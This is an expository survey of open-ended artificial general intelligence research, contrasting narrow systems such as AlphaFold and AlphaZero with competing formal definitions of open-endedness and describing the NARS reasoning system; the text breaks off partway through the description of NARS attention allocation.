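# Open-ended artificial general intelligence: the main research programmes and how they differ from narrow, task-based systems

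## Narrow, general and open-ended systems: the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can perform or learn about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. Researchers usually define it by contrast with narrow, or task-based, systems. A narrow system, such as a translation or chess program, is built or trained for a task fixed in advance, and its skill does not carry over to other tasks. The ambition to build AGI dates from the 1950s, but there is still no agreed test for whether a machine has achieved it, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE.

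Some researchers want a system that is open-ended as well as general, meaning that it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Such a system would keep acquiring abilities, and in some designs goals, that nobody had specified for it. Research programmes with this aim have tried logical reasoning, trial and error, simulated evolution, and robots that choose what to practise. Some of these programmes are much older than large language models (networks trained on vast amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT), which many people now equate with AGI.

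### A narrow system at work

AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, is a good example of a narrow system because its makers documented every stage of it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that predicts the shape directly. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training. This one takes the protein's amino acid sequence, along with similar sequences from related proteins, and outputs a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen.

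People chose the task, the training data, the scoring formula and the training procedure. Biologists had posed the task more than 50 years earlier. The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of shapes found by experiment, and the team trained only on structures released by 30 April 2018. The team's scoring formula compared the predicted positions of the atoms with the true ones and included several smaller terms. Training ended when the network stopped improving, after about 10 million samples and roughly a week, and was followed by four days of fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein. The team also designed the step that most resembles self-teaching. They used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental data.

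AlphaFold was tested independently in CASP, a competition held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. In the 2020 round, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

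AlphaFold's network does not change after training, even if a biologist submits a thousand new proteins. It estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is but cannot act on a low estimate. Accuracy falls sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, and predictions are poor for proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other, different chains. Jumper and colleagues looked to a future system to address the second weakness, and designers would have to build it. Narrowness also had advantages. Because the task was fixed, anyone could measure exactly how well AlphaFold performed it, which is rarely possible with open-ended systems.

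### The vocabulary of learning systems

A household robot can illustrate most of the terms that recur in this field. The robot's controller is the *agent*, and the house, including its furniture and inhabitants, is the *environment*. *Reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, such as one point for each cup it puts away and minus ten for each cup it breaks. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as slowing the arm when it holds glass. *Reinforcement learning* means learning a policy by trial and error from reward. The robot tries various grips, and those that lead to more reward become more likely. Nobody shows it the correct grip, whereas AlphaFold's training data contained the correct shapes.

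Programmers normally write an agent's reward for one kind of task. *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), part of Stanford University's hundred-year study of artificial intelligence (AI100), points out that this limits generality. One remedy is *intrinsic motivation*, a drive generated inside the agent. For example, a robot might earn reward for opening a cupboard whose contents it had predicted wrongly, whether or not anyone wanted the cupboard open.

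A *world model* is a learned predictor of what will happen next. A household robot with one can predict that a stack of plates will topple if it pulls out the bottom plate, and plan around that. *Continual learning* goes on throughout the system's working life, without a separate training phase. If the family buys a new dishwasher, for example, the robot learns to load it between its other chores. There is always a risk that new training will overwrite the old, so that the robot can load the dishwasher but no longer fold towels. *Transfer* means using something learned in one task to do another, as when practice with cups makes bottles easier to handle. A *curriculum* is the order in which the system is given its tasks, such as an empty shelf before a crowded sink.

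A *foundation model* is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A robot with one might understand "put the milk back" on its first day in a house, because the model would already have learned from text and pictures to connect milk with refrigerators.

### Breadth and open-endedness are separate properties

A general method can still produce narrow systems. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of a game and nothing else about how to play it. The program played against itself, at first at random, and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position its network produced a set of move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of the result. A search through possible continuations used both to arrive at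 better move probabilities **π**. When the game ended with result *z*, training adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then played the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, and once fully trained it played Stockfish 100 times without losing. The same algorithm worked for Go and for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, but the team trained a separate instance for each game. The AI100 panel's description fits programs of this family: a general method produced a narrow player.

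"General" can refer to what a system does now or to what it could learn to do. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, quotes an early statement, co-written by Wang, that a general system "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". By that definition, a newly built machine might count as general even if it could not yet do anything useful. Others count a system as general if it can solve the problems humans can solve, and Wang connects this definition with the view that language models are the right path. Much of the disagreement between the programmes is about which of these two kinds of system to build.

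Open-endedness differs from both kinds of breadth. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that existing systems tended to have breadth or open-endedness, but not both. Their examples, with AlphaFold added, fill four table cells.

| | Not open-ended | Open-ended, at least for a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, during its training |
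| **General** | A foundation model trained on a fixed dataset | Human culture and technology |

In the table, Hughes and colleagues judge AlphaGo by the succession of policies that training produced. Strong human players could study one of these policies and improve, and a later policy would still beat them in ways they had not foreseen. The training process is therefore open-ended, but a copy of AlphaGo taken out of training is as fixed as AlphaFold. The process is also limited to Go, so self-play of this kind cannot by itself lead to science that combines ideas from distant fields.

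Hughes and colleagues did not count foundation models as open-ended, because an observer who has learned all the regularities in a fixed dataset will learn nothing more from a model trained on it. They conceded that this argument weakens when developers keep retraining a model on new data, or when a model works with new material supplied during use. They were judging the models of 2024, and agents since built on language models have reopened the question of whether such systems are open-ended.

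Open-endedness also comes in degrees. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept surprising observers for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. This pattern is common, and much of the research on open-ended systems is about why they stop producing novelty.

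### A short history

The founders of the field had broader aims than building narrow systems. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a two-month study at Dartmouth College the next summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, "and improve themselves". They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

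Parts of the 1955 Dartmouth proposal resemble current work. Marvin Minsky warned that a machine limited to trial and error would get through a complicated environment only by "painfully slow steps". He wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings, now called a world model, and try out solutions in it first. Claude Shannon proposed starting machines in simple, indifferent environments and working up by easy stages, which is now called curriculum learning.

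The early attempts at general systems failed, and according to Wang, mainstream research turned to specific domains and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, also say that research turned because general intelligence was technically too hard and narrower work was of immediate practical use. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a product of this period. It combined a search through future moves with a function that scored positions, a design that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Programs like it depended on knowledge that experts had entered by hand, and adapting them to another problem took a great deal of further work.

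Research on specialised tasks also produced methods that apply more widely. Plaat's history of game-playing programs traces a shift from techniques that need knowledge of the particular game to techniques that learn useful features in many domains and generate their own examples. AlphaZero comes at the end of that history, and several of the open-ended research programmes use the same kind of reinforcement learning.

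The name "AGI" came into use while most of the field was still working on narrow problems. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not especially fond of the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives, and learned only some years later that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used it before. The book came out as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006). A workshop with about 40 participants was held the same year, followed by an annual conference from 2008 and a journal from 2009. The participants did not agree on a definition of AGI or on how to build it, but they shared the opinion that intelligence should be studied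 as a whole.

The community stayed small compared with the rest of AI, but in 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active projects in 37 countries, the largest more than 100 times the size of the smallest. A year later, AI100's panel still classed every state-of-the-art application of AI as narrow. Large language models soon made that description outdated and introduced the term "AGI" to a public that had never heard of the earlier projects.

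The word "open-ended" comes separately from artificial life, the study of life by trying to imitate it in software, hardware or chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work by Kristian Lindgren in 1991 and Thomas Ray in 1996. Evolution on Earth has kept producing new forms for about four billion years, and *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) says this is what most strongly distinguishes the living from the nonliving. Researchers wanted to know what it would take for a computer to do the same.

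Artificial life researchers usually built a virtual world, gave it the features of nature they thought essential, and watched how long it kept producing new forms. In Ray's Tierra, small computer programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for space and processing time. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* recounts that Tierra and its successor Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but that the novelty then tapered off. Ray considered a system alive if it could replicate itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. Tierra did not meet that standard. According to *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, tests on Tierra and similar worlds found a phase of growth after which adaptive success stagnated. This showed that copying, mutation and competition are not enough for open-ended evolution. Soros and colleagues report that from about 2008 some researchers began to connect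 the problem with ambitious goals in machine learning, and "open-endedness" came to describe even systems that do not evolve.

### The programmes, and what to ask of them

The two traditions now overlap. The AGI community produced NARS, Wang's system for reasoning with too little knowledge and time, and OpenCog Hyperon, in which Goertzel and others combine many kinds of reasoning over one shared memory. The Alberta Plan, a project by Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta, aims for an agent that learns everything from its own experience, and OaK is Sutton's design for such an agent. Artificial life gave rise to a line of evolutionary systems that starts with POET, in which simulated obstacle courses and the agents that cross them develop together. This line has led to agents that rewrite their own code. AdA belongs to a family of agents trained across very large numbers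 of generated worlds. Developmental roboticists build robots that choose their own goals. The main rivals to all of these are large language models and robots trained on large datasets.

Such different projects can be compared by who sets the goals, when learning happens, what the designers build in, and what role robots play. People set AlphaFold's goals, while an open-ended system must set at least some of its own. Learning can happen before a system goes into use or throughout its life. AlphaFold's layers embody facts about the geometry of triangles, and AlphaZero started with the rules of its game. A designer who builds in less must usually rely on the machine having more experience. Some researchers regard robots as indispensable to general intelligence, and others see them as one application among many.

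The last question, what a programme has shown, needs the most care. Wang, who has a competing system of his own, warns that researchers often claim an AGI system has a general capability after demonstrating only one instance of it. For example, a robot that has learned to stack three blocks has not shown that it can build other things. For each programme, it therefore matters how many different tasks its system has managed and whether the people who built the system also chose the tasks.

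## What "open-ended" means: the competing definitions

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "open-ended", and the main proposals concern different kinds of things. One describes how minds form, another a stream of products and whoever observes it, and another a supply of goals. Each keeps, changes or rejects part of an older definition of general intelligence, so they are easier to follow once that definition is clear.

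### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of the phrase into mathematics. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or probabilities for several actions. An environment μ is a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best agent always guesses one head and wins half the time. The formula has no separate symbol for goals because the rewards in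 each environment define the goal.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so they don't have to decide how much more an early reward should count than a late one. E is the set of all such environments whose rules a computer could calculate, including those that involve chance.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. The weighting rewards agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

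On this definition, a narrow system is one with a low total. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that environment has little weight in the total, and Deep Blue earns little in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because the crude learner earns some reward in almost every environment. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments it might be in.

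Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact value of Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore proposes a substitute. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But even 20 bits can change an environment's weight a millionfold, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of language as "highly nontrivial". The measure is therefore more useful for defining generality than for ranking actual machines.

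### Intelligence before there is a goal

Legg and Hutter's formula starts with an agent, an environment and a reward already in place. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to taking all three as given. The agent receives observations and sends out actions across a boundary, but the formula doesn't explain how that boundary formed. The environment is complete before the agent meets it, so the agent can discover how it behaves but cannot change what it is. The reward fixes the goal beforehand, and defining a goal already defines a problem. Weinbaum and Veitas think intelligence begins earlier, when a problem is taking shape.

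Weinbaum and Veitas argue that giving the agent a universal goal that includes all others would not remove the last objection. Such a goal would be absurd, they say, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of the included goals would hinder other goals. To have a goal is to have a particular perspective on the world, and they want to explain how a system acquires one.

They say the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, but E contains every computable environment whose rewards are suitably limited, including some with other programs that observe the agent and respond to it. Their objection about boundaries is harder to answer. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) partly answer it by modelling the agent as a small machine simulated inside a universal computer,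 so that the agent is part of its world. However, they still decide at the outset which machine is the agent.

Weinbaum and Veitas build their alternative on *individuation*, the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for the process by which something becomes distinct. They illustrate it with two people arguing. Neither position is settled while the argument lasts, and each remark changes what the other person might say next. If the two agree on something, they have a new shared position, which the points still in dispute may later extend or break up. *Sense-making* is individuation in thought. A world of separate, related objects gradually emerges from signals that at first meant nothing. This doesn't require someone to be there at the start to understand the signals, because the person or system that understands them forms during the same process.

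They call this process open-ended intelligence, and evolution is their main example. A wing looks like a solution to a problem, but nobody could have stated that problem before flying was useful to any creature. The same process happens on a smaller scale in a crowd where people speak different languages. People drift towards those they can understand and talk to them more often, and groups form without anyone planning them.

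Weinbaum and Veitas do offer some mathematics, though such accounts are often criticised as too loose to test. They measure how far a group's members depend on one another by adding up the uncertainty about each member and subtracting the uncertainty about the whole group. Two people who each answer yes or no at random score 0 if their answers are unrelated and 1 bit if they always agree. Dividing a group's score by the information it shares with everyone outside it shows how distinct the group is. A researcher could calculate this ratio for a simulated crowd and watch for boundaries forming.

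The measure of open-ended intelligence is much less definite. It is an unspecified function of two quantities, the group's integration and its "operational complexity", or how many different behaviours it can show. Weinbaum and Veitas say that a group has the highest operational complexity when its members act independently, but their formula gives such a group a score of zero, because it adds up shared information and independent members share none. They also grant a limited kind of intelligence to rivers and galaxies, which makes it hard to say what would count against the theory. They acknowledge that it is "not entirely clear" whether individuation can be quantified in general, and they leave a working simulation to future research. The charge is mostly fair, although it does not affect their criticism of Legg and Hutter. Even without the theory of individuation, one can ask whether a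 machine forms its own problems.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition that researchers could use in proofs and experiments. Their definition depends only on what a system produces and who is observing it. The system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, which could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or game-playing policies. After seeing the first *t* artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, artifact *T*. The loss, ℓ(*t*, *T*), is the size of the prediction error, and E[ ] means its average over random outcomes. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

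Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Learnability: for every *T*, and for all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The first condition is that if an observer stops learning at some point, then however hard a future artifact is for them to predict, a harder one comes later. The second is that if the observer keeps watching, each additional artifact makes later ones easier to predict. For a student following another laboratory's work, the papers meet both conditions if they grow steadily more surprising but reading the earlier ones always helps with the next.

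The simplest loss that satisfies both conditions is ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. After ten artifacts, the loss is 1 for the eleventh, 10 for the twentieth and 90 for the hundredth, so later artifacts are always less predictable. After fifty artifacts, the loss for the hundredth falls to 50. A system with this loss is therefore open-ended.

A television showing random noise does not meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Suppose each dot on the screen takes one of 256 shades of grey with equal probability. An observer who starts with wrong ideas about the mixture of shades will predict better after watching for a while, so the noise is learnable at first. Once the observer knows that all shades are equally likely, the loss stays at 8 bits per dot. Hughes and colleagues say the novelty ends at this point. Read strictly, their formula rules out novelty from the start, because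 later frames are never harder to predict than earlier ones.

In the third case, somebody keeps switching the television to a random channel, and each channel has its own arbitrary pattern. Each switch may surprise the observer, so the sequence can be novel. But it is not learnable, because the channels are unrelated and watching twenty of them does not help the observer predict the twenty-first.

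The two conditions exclude both kinds of noise, but some dull systems still meet them. One example is a walker who tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. The best prediction of the walker's position at step *T* is the last observed position, at step *t*, and the average squared error of that prediction is exactly *T* − *t*. If the artifacts are the walker's positions and the loss is the squared error, the walker is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues suggest that subtracting an estimate of pure chance from the loss may help in practice. That would exclude the walker, but it is not part of the definition.

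### Which observer, and for how long

Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, who would find the designs both new and instructive. It is not open-ended to a mouse, which would find every design new but learn nothing from any of them, or to an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft, which would understand all the designs and find none of them new.

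The observer's loss also determines what is interesting. The student who reads another laboratory's papers ignores the fonts and tries to predict the methods and results. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent a more interesting sequence and declare the system open-ended.

Some researchers in artificial life doubt that anyone can fix a measure of open-endedness in advance. An observer who measured only the wingspan of aircraft, for example, would miss the invention of the jet engine. *TerraLingua* (2026) argues that most definitions require researchers to choose beforehand which entities and dimensions to analyse, although open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody fully anticipates. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*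 (2025) makes the same point and prefers to sort novelty into three types: variation within a model, innovation that changes the model, and change in the framework from which the model is built. Hughes and colleagues accept that observers will disagree, but reply that open-endedness can be measured once someone specifies the observer. They suggest using human judges, language models or a learning algorithm.

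*ROTATE* (2025), which describes a way to train agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, uses the definition as the formal standard for calling its method open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses it as a structured way to identify the risks that an unpredictable system poses to its observer.

Taken literally, both conditions apply to an infinite sequence, which no one can observe in full. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each observer a time horizon τ and call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions up to then. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so its horizon is about a month. The limit can also lie in the observer. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles in a sensible order would find the sequence open-ended until their memory was full. After that, they would forget earlier articles as they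 read new ones and struggle with topics that build on what they had forgotten, such as the chain rule if they no longer knew what a derivative was.

### Novelty alone, and then goals

A year earlier, a group of mainly European researchers in developmental robotics and machine learning had proposed a more permissive definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre et al., 2023). They complained that others combined open-endedness with autonomy, curiosity, abstraction and much else, and they wanted to isolate the one property that distinguished it. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time *t*, there is a later time *t′* at which it will produce something the observer considers new. The process can repeat itself for any length of time in between.

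It follows that an open-ended process must produce infinitely many different things, because however many it has produced, it will later produce another new one. This separates open-ended learning from continual learning, in which an agent might keep adapting to a changing environment by switching among the same five policies forever.

The two definitions give different verdicts on simple sequences.

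| Sequence | Hughes and colleagues | Sigaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Television noise | Not open-ended: later frames are no harder to predict | Open-ended in practice, if every unfamiliar frame counts as new |
| Random channels | Not open-ended: earlier channels give no help with later ones | Open-ended, if the supply of different channels never runs out |
| Counting 1, 2, 3 and so on | Not open-ended once the observer knows the rule | Open-ended for an undemanding observer |
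| The coin-tosser's walk | Open-ended, with squared error as the loss | Open-ended: the walker keeps reaching new places |

Sigaud and colleagues themselves raised the problem with counting. Their definition lets the observer insist on things that are "substantially new", but does not specify what that means.

Sigaud and colleagues then apply the definition to goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what has happened. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, it also depends on the agent's current goal, so the same arm movement might earn a robot a reward when the goal is to push a cup but none when the goal is to lift it. They consider a learning problem open-ended if an open-ended process supplies the goals. The goals can come from the environment, from the agent alone, or from the agent with suggestions from others. They call an agent that generates all its own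 goals *autotelic*.

Supplying endless goals is easy if they are all alike. A robot could aim for 1 metre per second, then 1.5, then 1.75, and keep setting targets closer to its top speed without ever reaching it. Sigaud and colleagues call a problem first-order when all its goals come from one space, such as the space of speeds. In a second-order problem, new spaces of goals also keep appearing. A robot that has been practising speeds might start setting goals for where objects are, and later for how to stack them. This is closer to child development, though they concede that the new spaces could be trivial too.

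Sigaud and colleagues propose two practical tests. The first, from earlier work by Cartoni and Baldassarre, lets a robot run for a long time without tasks or rewards, then gives it tasks drawn at random from the same environment. This measures how much useful skill the robot has picked up, but not whether it would go on learning. The second test counts new goals over time and extrapolates the curve. The agent counts as open-ended if the total keeps rising, even logarithmically, rather than levelling off. A rising curve can still flatten later, so this test is better at ruling out open-endedness than at establishing it.

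### Improvement as a further condition

The coin-tosser gets no better at anything, and neither definition requires it to. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their definition does not require progress. Zhu and Van Roy make the same criticism of both definitions in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026). They argue that an agent can keep producing novel, learnable policies without acquiring any information that would help it perform better.

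They propose to measure how much an agent must know in order to do well. They confine themselves to *bandit* problems, named after the one-armed bandit or slot machine, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choices never alter the situation. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

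Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is how much information about those facts the choice of action reflects. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. In other words, there must always be more reward to gain, and gaining it must always require learning more.

An ordinary row of slot machines does not qualify as open-ended. Choosing the best of 1,024 machines takes at most 10 bits of information, and after that there is nothing useful left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy devised an environment that does qualify, the "insatiable linear bandit". It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus some noise. Turning on 100 unknown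 switches gives an average reward of −100. An agent that knows those 100 values will turn on only the positive ones, about 16 switches, and can expect a reward of about 8. It can increase that expected reward only by learning about more switches.

Two obvious strategies fail here. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent draws a plausible set of values and acts as if they were true. Every draw contains infinitely many promising switches, and the agent tries to turn them all on. An agent that restricts itself to the first thousand switches eventually learns all it can about them and stops improving. Zhu and Van Roy proved that an agent that gradually widens its range can keep learning at the required rate. However, a designer still has to supply the schedule for widening it, and nobody has extended the definition to environments that the agent's actions change, such as a household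 robot's kitchen.

### Open-ended and narrow at once

By Zhu and Van Roy's definition, even a world as narrow as a row of switches is open-ended. Their definition doesn't include the range of tasks, and neither do those of Hughes and colleagues or Sigaud and colleagues. All three treat narrowness as a separate matter, although a first-order problem whose goals are all speeds comes close to what most people mean by "narrow". Legg and Hutter treat narrowness as a matter of degree. Weinbaum and Veitas's criterion is whether the problem was fixed in advance, so even AIXI, the best possible agent by Legg and Hutter's measure, is limited by their criterion. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, uses Weinbaum and Veitas's idea to distinguish AGI from the pursuit of fixed metrics. He suggests replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope", since a system can cover a very wide range of tasks and still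 be unable to go beyond that range.

AlphaGo shows how far the definitions diverge. Hughes and colleagues judge it by the policies its training produced and count it as both open-ended and narrow. Its narrowness even helps, since the rules of Go keep the search manageable and people can appreciate the discoveries largely because they invented the game.

Whether AlphaGo counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would not find any of its policies novel. An average player would be surprised sooner than an expert, but would eventually stop learning because the moves would be too strange to imitate. Go also has a finite number of positions, so the process must end at some point, which makes AlphaGo only finitely open-ended.

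Open-endedness also doesn't guarantee that a system has explored its domain thoroughly. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which researchers searched for weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and found strategies that beat these programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs still had gaps in their play after a long run of novel and learnable policies.

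AlphaGo does less well by the other definitions. It would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, for the same reason Deep Blue would. Weinbaum and Veitas would not count it as open-ended, because people supplied the board, the rules and the aim of winning.

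## NARS: reasoning with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) assumes that knowledge and computing resources are limited. In contrast, AIXI, the theoretical agent that ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, would need more computing power than any machine could have. *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) summarises Wang's definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, a finished copy of AlphaFold has no intelligence because it no longer adapts.

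Hammer and Lofthouse's *'OpenNARS for Applications'* (2020) sets out what a machine must do under this assumption. Its processing power and memory are finite, so each step of reasoning must take roughly the same short time, and the machine must forget some things to make room for others. It must work in real time, because events continue while it reasons. It must also always be open to new tasks, including ones its designers never thought of. Wang describes such a system as general in the sense that it "can try to solve all representable problems", with no guarantee of success. The designers build in a logic and a way of dividing attention, and the system gets its knowledge from experience or from what people tell it.

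### Truth as a record of evidence

NARS stores knowledge as statements in a formal language, Narsese. The simplest kind is the *inheritance statement*, such as "robin → bird", which means a robin is a kind of bird. NARS draws conclusions using the rules of Non-Axiomatic Logic, or NAL. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, lists nine levels of NAL, from inheritance through if-then statements to time, action and self-monitoring.

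In ordinary logic, a single penguin makes "all birds fly" false. NAL counts evidence instead. A kind of bird that flies is positive evidence for "bird → flyer", and a kind that does not is negative evidence. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total, the statement's truth value consists of two numbers:

frequency f = w⁺/w

confidence c = w/(w + k)

The constant k is usually 1. Five heads in ten tosses of a coin and fifty heads in a hundred both give a frequency of 0.5, but the confidence is 0.91 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Confidence measures how stable the frequency would be as new evidence arrives, not the probability that the statement is true. It never reaches 1, so NARS can revise any belief, which is why Wang calls the system "non-axiomatic".

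Three rules each derive a conclusion from two statements that share a term. In the table, every premise has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, as if nine observations out of nine had supported it.

| Rule | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | robin → bird | bird → flyer | robin → flyer | 1 | 0.81 |
| Induction | robin → flyer | robin → bird | bird → flyer | 1 | 0.45 |
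| Abduction | bird → flyer | robin → flyer | robin → bird | 1 | 0.45 |

Deduction multiplies the premises' values, giving f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂, so confidence falls with each step in a chain of deductions. Induction generalises from an example, and abduction guesses a category from a shared property. Both can easily be wrong (bats fly but are not birds), so NAL counts each inference as at most one observation's worth of evidence. For induction, f = f₁ and c = f₂c₁c₂/(f₂c₁c₂ + k). For abduction, f₁ and f₂ are swapped. With k = 1, neither rule can give a confidence above 0.5, however certain the premises are.

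*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) points out that the induction formula is odd from a statistician's point of view. A statistician would want to know how common birds and flyers are before generalising from robins, but NARS keeps no such base rates because it avoids assuming figures it has no evidence for. The paper compares NARS with PLN, a probabilistic logic by Goertzel and others that does use base rates. The two logics often give similar results when those rates are highly uncertain.

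### Merging evidence, and counting it once

Weak conclusions become stronger through *revision*, which merges two beliefs about the same statement by adding up their evidence. Suppose a household robot looks for clean plates in the left-hand cupboard on four mornings and finds them on three. Its belief that the plates are there has f = 3/4 = 0.75 and c = 4/5 = 0.80. On four later mornings it finds them there only once, which gives f = 0.25 and c = 0.80. The merged belief rests on four successes in eight, so f = 4/8 = 0.50 and c = 8/9 = 0.89. The robot is now less able to predict where the plates will be, but its estimate is based on more evidence.

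This sum is right only if the two sets of observations are independent. If the robot counted its first four mornings twice, it would have six successes in eight, and its confidence would rise from 0.80 to 0.89 without any new evidence. A reasoning system could easily make this mistake by deriving a statement from its own consequences, and repeating the loop would push the confidence towards 1. OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), the version that Hammer and Lofthouse built for practical use, therefore gives every input an identification number. It stores with each conclusion the numbers of the inputs used to derive it, and does not combine two premises that share a number.

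Revision also determines how fast the system learns. If a belief's frequency of 0.75 comes from three successes in four trials, one more failure lowers it to 0.60. If it comes from 300 successes in 400 trials, one more failure lowers it only to 0.748. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon see this as an advantage over reward-based methods that require programmers to choose a learning rate. The drawback is that a belief based on a lot of old evidence is slow to change when the world changes.

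### Dividing attention

Even a modest stock of beliefs allows far more inferences than a machine has time for. ONA keeps inputs and conclusions in a queue of fixed capacity. When a new item enters a full queue, the item with the lowest priority drops out. Fresh input has priority 1, and a conclusion's priority is the product of four numbers:

- the priority of the event that triggered the inference;
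- the priority of the concept that supplied the other premise, or the strength of the link if the inference followed a learned prediction;
- the conclusion's *expectation*, c(f − ½) + ½, which combines frequency and confidence in one number;
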